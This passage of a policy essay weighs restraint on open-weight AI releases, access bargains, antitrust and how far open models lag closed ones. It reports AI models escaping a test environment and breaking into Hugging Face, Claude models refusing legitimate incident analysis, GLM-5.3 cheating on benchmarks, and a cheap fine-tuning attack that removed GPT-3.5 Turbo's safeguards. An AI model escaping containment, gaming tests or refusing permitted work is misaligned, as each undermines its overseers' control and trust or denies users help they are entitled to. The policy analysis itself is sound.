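| Weights licensed to a government | Provider can set them before delivery | Updates and support only | Mostly up to the recipient government | Any licence fee, plus computing power, staff and security |
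| Published weights | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | None | Up to whoever runs each copy | Computing power and staff |

A hosted service gives a negotiator the most leverage and the recipient the least independence. Calling it "sovereign AI", as the US government has begun to do, doesn't change this. Under the American offers described in Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), the partner country decides how to configure its systems and sets the rules for their use, but the underlying advanced chips, frontier models and cloud services remain American or under American control.

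Hosting a model doesn't automatically make it safe. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024), who compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Unlike a developer that has released its model's weights, a company that discovers this on its own service can close the account.

Subsidies make a hosted service affordable, but someone has to fund them. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised less than $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy access to American AI, according to Dennis and colleagues. Companies could instead charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

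A government that licenses the weights can keep its data at home and doesn't have to worry that the model will suddenly stop working. Other states don't get the model free, so their fallback stays the same unless the weights leak. But as with a one-off payment, the provider can't take the weights back if the government breaks its promises. It can only withhold the next version.

### What a free model can buy

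Publishing weights has a drawback for anyone who wants a commitment in return. A published model is worth the same to a state whether or not it signs the agreement, so no state would accept even a small obligation to get the model. The provider could threaten to stop publishing, but carrying out the threat would punish every country for the conduct of one.

Goodwill seems a poor substitute for leverage, though it may help with diplomacy in general and some supporters of open release hope it will be enough. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. Sharma reports that Malaysia retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Any goodwill China had earned by giving the model away did not outweigh what the United States could threaten.

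A grateful government might not offer the right commitments, either. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop, reports that many middle powers and emerging economies worry mainly about dependence and economic subordination, and that catastrophic cross-border risks seem remote to them. The memo also finds that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, an impression reinforced by the withdrawal of Anthropic's models that month. A record of open release might make a provider's other promises easier to believe, and so make a bargain easier to reach, but the provider would still need something to offer.

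A more convincing reply is that the provider can publish the model and attach conditions to what people need to use it, such as computing power. Suppose a free model is worth 80 to a state if it has enough computing power to serve its whole population, but only 30 if it has to rely on the few servers it owns. If the provider reserves the extra computing power for signatories, the state gains 50 by signing. It will sign if that means giving up something it values at 30, and the provider can still cut off the computing power if the state cheats.

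Open release weakens a bargain over access to models, but better free models can strengthen one over chips and cloud services. If the next release is worth 120 with the extra computing power and 40 without it, the value added by that computing power grows to 80.

The Carnegie Endowment article proposes deals of this sort. The United States would help its companies supply data centres and public-service applications to countries such as Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia. In return it would seek "narrow but meaningful commitments", including alignment on export controls and the removal of Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. These commitments would serve American security policy, but the same kind of deal could also be used to secure limits on AI development.

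It works only while computing power is scarce. In the example, a rival cloud that raised the value of staying out from 30 to 60 would shrink the gap to 20, and the state would refuse. In July 2025 only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large quantities, according to the Carnegie article. But Chinese cloud companies were already charging 20 to 40% less than American ones in Southeast Asia, and DeepSeek's models could run on Huawei chips. Smaller models that run on ordinary servers also reduce what a state loses by refusing.

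A provider could also publish most of its models and bargain over access to the rest. The Stanford memo suggests that even countries that are content with open models for most purposes may want frontier models for a few demanding tasks, and might make safety and security commitments to get them. According to the memo, this is unlikely to work with states that have nothing the United States particularly wants.

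Other supporters of open release don't think leverage should be the aim. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) proposes treating open-source AI for civilian uses as a global public good, with American developers releasing competitive open models and cooperating with Chinese ones on safety. On this view, getting better tools to billions of people sooner matters more than giving diplomats something to trade.

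The size of that sacrifice depends on which models developers stop releasing. Much of what India wants from open models, such as translation and better public services, doesn't need frontier models, and older models would stay free. The loss is the difference between the models people would have had and the ones they would still have. In the earlier example, when the lag grows from ten months to fifteen, every state loses 10 points, whether or not it signs, so 150 states lose 1,500 points in total. The bargain is worth having only if the commitments it secures prevent more harm than that.

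Nobody can yet reliably estimate the harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that it is unclear how much riskier open-weight models are than closed ones, and how well safeguards for them work. The loss to 150 countries is hard to justify if the risk is small, but if it is large, free models could hurt the people they are supposed to help. Dennis and colleagues point out that a biological weapon or other cross-border disaster might do the most damage in poorer countries, which have the fewest resources to respond.

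## The case that restraint is a bid for monopoly

A rule against publishing capable models would benefit companies that sell access to closed ones and strengthen the bargaining position of those companies' home countries. Some critics conclude that this is the real purpose of restraint and that safety is an excuse.

### What closed-model companies stand to gain

Free models limit both what companies can charge for closed ones and what a negotiator can ask in return for access. Withholding them would therefore greatly benefit a country's AI companies, even if its government wanted only the negotiating leverage.

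Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser in Washington, makes the commercial charge in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, that smaller firms would lose the open models they build on, and that business customers would have to buy API access from a company like Anthropic. He compares this to letting makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generics and make it so expensive that no generics reach the market.

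The argument became heated in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of American frontier models. Reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The signatories make most of the economic arguments behind the monopoly accusation, though they don't accuse anyone themselves. They argue that open weights lower costs by creating competition in model development, cloud services, chips and applications. Customers who can run a model anywhere also keep control of their data and don't get stuck with one supplier. They say a handful of closed models would be "single points of failure", which could go wrong in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

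They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a problem with depending on closed models. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The staff then switched to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and worked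 out what had happened. Anthropic could presumably fix this by giving trusted security teams a less restricted model, but those teams would still need Anthropic's permission.

Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories. They include Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta, and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic is not on the published list, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the company as the most prominent holdout.

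This list complicates the charge of commercial self-interest. Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell closed models and would also gain if free rivals disappeared. But signing committed them to little, because the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model. Many signatories also profit from openness. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent servers to them. Almost everyone in this dispute has a financial interest, so that alone is a poor reason to dismiss an argument.

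In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied ever advocating a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei says that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do little for safety, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and disputes the letter's claim about defence, arguing that an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to roll out.

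That is a reasonable answer to the accusation about a ban. It is less helpful to supporters of an access bargain, because they would have developers withhold some of the harmless models that Amodei calls a public good.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to protect established companies instead of the public. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, is the best-known person to accuse Anthropic of this. In October 2025 he said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

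Sacks returned to the subject when Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return. He would rather make companies liable for the harm their products cause than have officials approve models in advance.

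Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five elements of a possible law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build more advanced AI, and controls on the pace of the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, adding that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

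Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million assessment would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $5 billion, and half at one that earns $10 million. But lawmakers can exempt small companies. If they exempted those with revenue below $500 million, no company would pay more than 1% of its revenue for the assessment. Amodei says in a post archived by The Code that SB 53, a California AI law, set its cut-off at $500 million. He also says that Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them, which would help challengers, including developers of open-weight models. In a reply to critics reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that whether regulation protects big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

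Exempting small companies would do much less to answer the same complaint about open-release restraint. A small firm that customises a free model may have no test to pay for, but it still loses the next model it would have customised. An exemption can't restore that model, because the rule applies to the large developer that would have published it.

Lobbying can also produce rules that are too weak. MacCarthy reports that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, and that this seems to be partly because Nvidia and the Little Tech Association campaigned successfully for it. Nvidia gains from that exclusion much as Anthropic might gain from a restriction. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) also asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and other members of the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests.

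Other critics want regulation but don't trust the companies to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word, because big business is the "father of the regulations" and doesn't need to capture them.

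### Denying a technology and selling it back

Dennis and colleagues worry about coercion, and the international version of the charge adds collusion. On this view, supplier countries would act as a cartel, jointly withholding free models and then trading access for concessions.

Leaders outside the West have already objected to concentration in AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the 2025 BRICS summit that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Neither was responding to a plan to limit open-weight releases, and China has an obvious interest in opposing American-led groups. Still, a government with these views would probably see such a plan as confirming them.

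India's experience with nuclear technology shows what the charge might look like. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on nuclear exports. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to give up such weapons. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister and later foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in a 1998 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. In 2008 the suppliers allowed nuclear sales to India again, after it promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and continue its moratorium on tests.

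Someone who suspects a cartel can point out that the suppliers first denied India nuclear technology and then sold it on conditions. But the suppliers had a real safety reason for restricting it, because India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The deal also brought inspections that India had refused before. India got good terms partly because it had built its own weapons and reactors during the years of denial, which the suppliers had not wanted.

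The charge could be stronger for AI than it was for reactors. Nobody was giving reactors away, whereas many countries already use free AI models, and restraint would end the supply of new ones. Much depends on what the suppliers ask for. A promise not to build systems that could help make biological weapons protects everyone, including the country that promises, while a promise to buy American cloud services mostly protects American cloud companies. A negotiator who asked for the second promise would have trouble denying the charge.

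### When rivals agree to withhold a product

A company can usually decide on its own not to publish a model, but it takes a much bigger legal risk if it agrees with its competitors that none of them will. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing and agreed cuts in output, without studying their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. A pact against releasing open weights resembles a cut in output, but the companies would call it a safety standard and ask for the more lenient approach.

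A safety rationale might not protect leading AI developers from antitrust liability if they agreed to stop releasing open-weight models. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The court replied that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' views on safety cooperation, thinks this case arguably prevents officials from weighing benefits such as safety against harm to competition.

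European law raises similar problems. *AI & antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers and concluded that several could infringe Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101 allows an exception if an agreement improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pact against open release would probably have most trouble meeting the consumer-benefit condition, because consumers who use free models would lose them.

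In a related case, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

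The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to slow down is illegal even if the companies sincerely fear the technology, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. These are only allegations so far, but a pact against open weights might be easier to attack, because the companies would be agreeing to keep a free alternative to their own products off the market.

Congress could create an exemption, and a narrow one has some support. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 to let AI developers share information about threats. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for a targeted measure, saying that American companies are not working together to stop foreign rivals from copying their models through distillation. But an exemption for sharing warnings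 about hackers would not give companies permission to withhold products.

An exemption wide enough for a coordinated slowdown has met much more resistance. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for one, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance, such as Justice Department letters telling companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

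Governments that sign an access bargain could avoid most of the antitrust risk by passing laws to restrict open release, instead of relying on a pact between developers. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another, and American antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby for one. Legislation would not satisfy Sacks or Carney, however, because they think the companies would be writing the law.

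### What self-interest proves

Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to discount its testimony, but it isn't evidence that the testimony is false, since a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary.

Suppose a company that sells only closed models would call for restraint 90% of the time, whether open release were dangerous or safe. Its call should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Now suppose a company that depends on open models would call for restraint 50% of the time if open release were dangerous, but only 5% of the time if it were safe. Its call should multiply a listener's odds that open release is dangerous by ten, because the company is ten times as likely to make that call if the danger is real.

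Outsiders would therefore learn very little from a pledge by Anthropic not to publish frontier weights, because its business already depends on keeping them private. They would learn far more from a similar pledge by Meta or Alibaba. Anthropic has made sacrifices in other areas, and VandeHei and Allen report that it recently delayed the training of its next model by six weeks. The delay is some evidence that Amodei sincerely wants to slow down, but it has little bearing on whether open-weight models should be restricted.

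Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes that Amodei prove his sincerity through a much larger sacrifice, by supporting a law that would make companies publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Companies could keep internal models private. Gold believes the law would slow the race. Amodei's support would be strong evidence of good faith, but the law would make every frontier model on the market impossible to recall and would leave a negotiator with no access to withhold. Whether a proposal's supporter would lose or profit from it doesn't determine whether it is good policy.

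### How to tell a safety rule from a cartel

Four design features would make a rule requiring restraint less useful to a cartel without making it much less useful for safety.

The most important safeguard is for someone independent to set the threshold above which a model should not be published. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, faced competition from plastic conduit, and the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on allowing it in its electrical code. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. There were real arguments about whether plastic was safe in a fire, but steel companies should not have been able to decide the matter, and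 for the same reason companies that sell closed models should not decide which open models are too capable to publish.

Price limits would directly reduce the profits from restraint. At the prices quoted earlier, a ministry that needs a billion output tokens a year would pay $1,150 with MiniMax M2.5 and $25,000 with Claude Opus 4.6. If restraint forced it to switch, the seller would collect most of the difference. A rule could require developers to serve affected users at close to what a comparable open model would have cost them. The provider could still cut off a state that cheats, but its companies would gain much less from the scarcity of open models. Someone would have to check the developers' costs, and developers might respond to the rule by offering a slower or more limited service.

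An expiry date would keep a temporary restriction on open-weight releases from permanently shielding leading developers from competition. The dangers change as software companies fix vulnerabilities and governments prepare for biological attacks, and a restriction loses most of its purpose once equally capable models are freely available elsewhere. If the restriction lapsed unless an independent body renewed it, the burden of proof at each renewal would fall on the companies that benefit from it rather than on the people it harms.

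The rule should also bind the people who make it. Closed models above the threshold should face the same safety tests as open ones, and developers should have to stop selling a closed model that fails. MacCarthy and Anthropic both support using the same tests. Supplier governments should accept the inspections and development limits they ask of others. Otherwise they would be exempt from their own rules, the feature of the nuclear treaty that Singh found most offensive.

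| Critic | What would probably help | What objection would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July letter | A threshold based on demonstrated harm | Withholding models that are useful but harmless |
| Sacks | An exemption for small developers | Any system of advance approval |
| Noah and Karpf | Independent thresholds and equal tests | Few, if the companies do not draft the rule |
| Hanley and Rao | A public law instead of a private pact | Any broad antitrust exemption |
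| Gold | None of the four features | Letting companies sell closed models at all |
| Governments offered the bargain | Price limits, expiry dates and equal obligations | The loss of free models, if they had no say in it |

The objection about harmless models is the hardest to remove. To protect the bargain, the threshold would have to cover some harmless models because they are useful, and no safety test could justify that. Supporters would have to argue openly that the nonproliferation commitments secured by scarcity outweigh its harm. If a group of companies made that argument, it would be close to the one the Supreme Court rejected in the engineers' case. A legislature could accept it, but would then owe something to the users who lose free models, which makes price limits more than optional.

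## How far behind free models are, and how long the gap lasts

Restraint on open-weight releases can only protect the lead that closed models have, and that lead is short. Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the model and the test. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the state needed a lag of fifteen months before it would sign.

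### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the gap is to match scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

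By 3 December the lag was 93 days. It grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model, then drops. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If nobody had published a better open model in the hundred days before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would have climbed to about 195 days and then fallen to 64. Estimates therefore depend a lot on whether the researcher measures just after a release or just before the next one.

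Another method compares models' time horizons. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the longest tasks a model can complete reliably. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research did this for hacking tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind. The best models' time horizon had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open models could handle tasks roughly half as long.

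A month of lag means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that cyber time horizons, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, were doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a closed model with a four-month lead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its open rival can, and a seven-month lead raises the ratio to 2.8. Newer models have since exceeded the projection, so the real ratios are probably higher.

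Governments also run expert-built tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which put it four months behind.

AISI also tested the models in simulated computer networks. One, called The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Overall, it estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The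 true lag may be slightly shorter, since AISI didn't tune its set-up to maximize the open models' performance.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tested it in April 2026 and reported on 1 May that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

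CAISI combines its test results using a method based on item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

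Much of the disagreement about the gap comes from whether developers could have seen the test questions in advance. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models on similar ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

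Some tests have also become too easy to show a gap. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition maths problems and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but on PortBench they scored 42% and 80%. A high score can also be misleading if the model cheated. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, doing this.

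The research group Epoch AI tries to smooth out such quirks by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Epoch had found a three-month gap in October 2025. But the index is imprecise for any single model. Epoch's accompanying data give the open model Kimi K2.6 an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point average gap.

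The testers also disagree about which skills lag most. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models four months behind overall, but six to seven months behind in hacking and about seven behind in working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Private tests seem the better guide to how a model would perform on a government's own problems, because nobody has published those problems as a benchmark. This favours the longer estimates of the gap.

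### Where GLM-5.3 and the Kimi models stand

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held its weights back for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws. That was better than Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's broader cyber index, so looking only at CyberGym would understate the lag.

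A model that is six months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

How far an open model trails the best models can depend on the task. In July, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking skills. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

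Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed models. Clark has a commercial interest in that being true, but Kimi K3's results fit the description.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that at its launch in October it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, so the October and December figures may not be comparable. In hacking, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as a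 closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Average of the leading models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
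| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

### How the gap closes when leading developers stop publishing

Even if every leading developer stopped publishing weights, others would still eventually catch up with today's closed models. They could copy a model's behaviour through distillation, steal its weights, work out the same methods themselves or wait for training to become cheaper. An end to open releases would affect these routes very differently.

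Distillation needs only access to a closed model's answers. The security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, the copying was fast, because GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

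The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If closed models refuse most requests to write attacks, a developer training on their outputs would collect few examples of attacks. Safeguards on a closed model might therefore limit which abilities others can copy from it, as well as who can misuse it directly.

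If leading developers stopped releasing open weights, distillation would barely slow, because it uses answers from models that developers sell access to. The change would mainly hurt small teams that lack a good model of their own to train on those answers. An access bargain could make distillation easier, because the officials and contractors of every government that signs would have a new way to collect answers. A provider can make copying harder by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but like the precautions Justen lists, this makes the offer a little less valuable.

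Stealing a leading model's weights immediately closes the gap for whoever holds them. Ending open-weight releases would not prevent theft and would make it more tempting, because the best stolen model is worth more when the best free one is worse. A government that steals a model will probably keep it secret, though, so the models other states can fall back on stay the same unless the weights leak again. Theft therefore threatens a bargain with a few capable states much more than one with a hundred ordinary ones. Better security at the developers would do far more to prevent it than any rule on publishing weights.

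Rediscovery is harder to observe. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking exercises, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began solving some of the exercises in early 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did too within months. The scores cannot show whether Moonshot developed this ability independently or learned from closed models' answers. Either way, a developer that knows a task is possible has a good reason to keep trying.

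Published weights don't show how a developer trained the model, so withholding them would slow a well-funded rival only slightly. Withholding the technical papers as well would probably slow it more, but a restraint agreement that covers only weights lets developers keep publishing those papers.

Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less and less computing power, which lets developers with fewer chips catch up. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10^25, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5. If the estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the computing power.

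Withholding new weights could make the most difference to post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", Z.ai wrote in its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2. Anyone who downloads a strong base model can attempt something similar without paying for the earlier training. If Z.ai and Moonshot kept their next base models private, only outsiders would lose that shortcut. They could still improve the base models already released, as Llama-3-405B showed.

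Restraint in releasing open-weight models would therefore hold back universities, small companies and most governments for longer than it would hold back a large developer or a state with a good intelligence service, as in the earlier calculation.

### When companies hold back their best closed models

The gap could also widen without any agreement on open weights, because developers have started to withhold some closed models too, and rivals cannot easily distil a model they cannot query. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders instead of putting it on general sale. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

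Public comparisons would not show a lead held in unreleased models. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company stops releasing its best models, open models will appear to catch up even if the company is moving further ahead.

So far, withholding a model does not seem to have delayed free equivalents much. Five months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived", with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example. Free models usually trail closed models on general sale by about as long. But Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Epoch's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was a little more than five months behind. Anthropic also released Fable 5 in June, and rivals could learn from it, so the case isn't a clean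 test of withholding.

There are better reasons to expect the gap to widen. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, above what the earlier trend predicted. The best closed models took more than eight months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, then gained another 16 in less than seven months. If Epoch's scale has stayed consistent, open models could remain the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Developers of open-weight models see much less of that feedback because many people run the models on their own machines.

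A slowdown by the leading developers would shrink their lead. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is nearly half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. If open developers kept their usual pace, a few more such delays could eliminate it.

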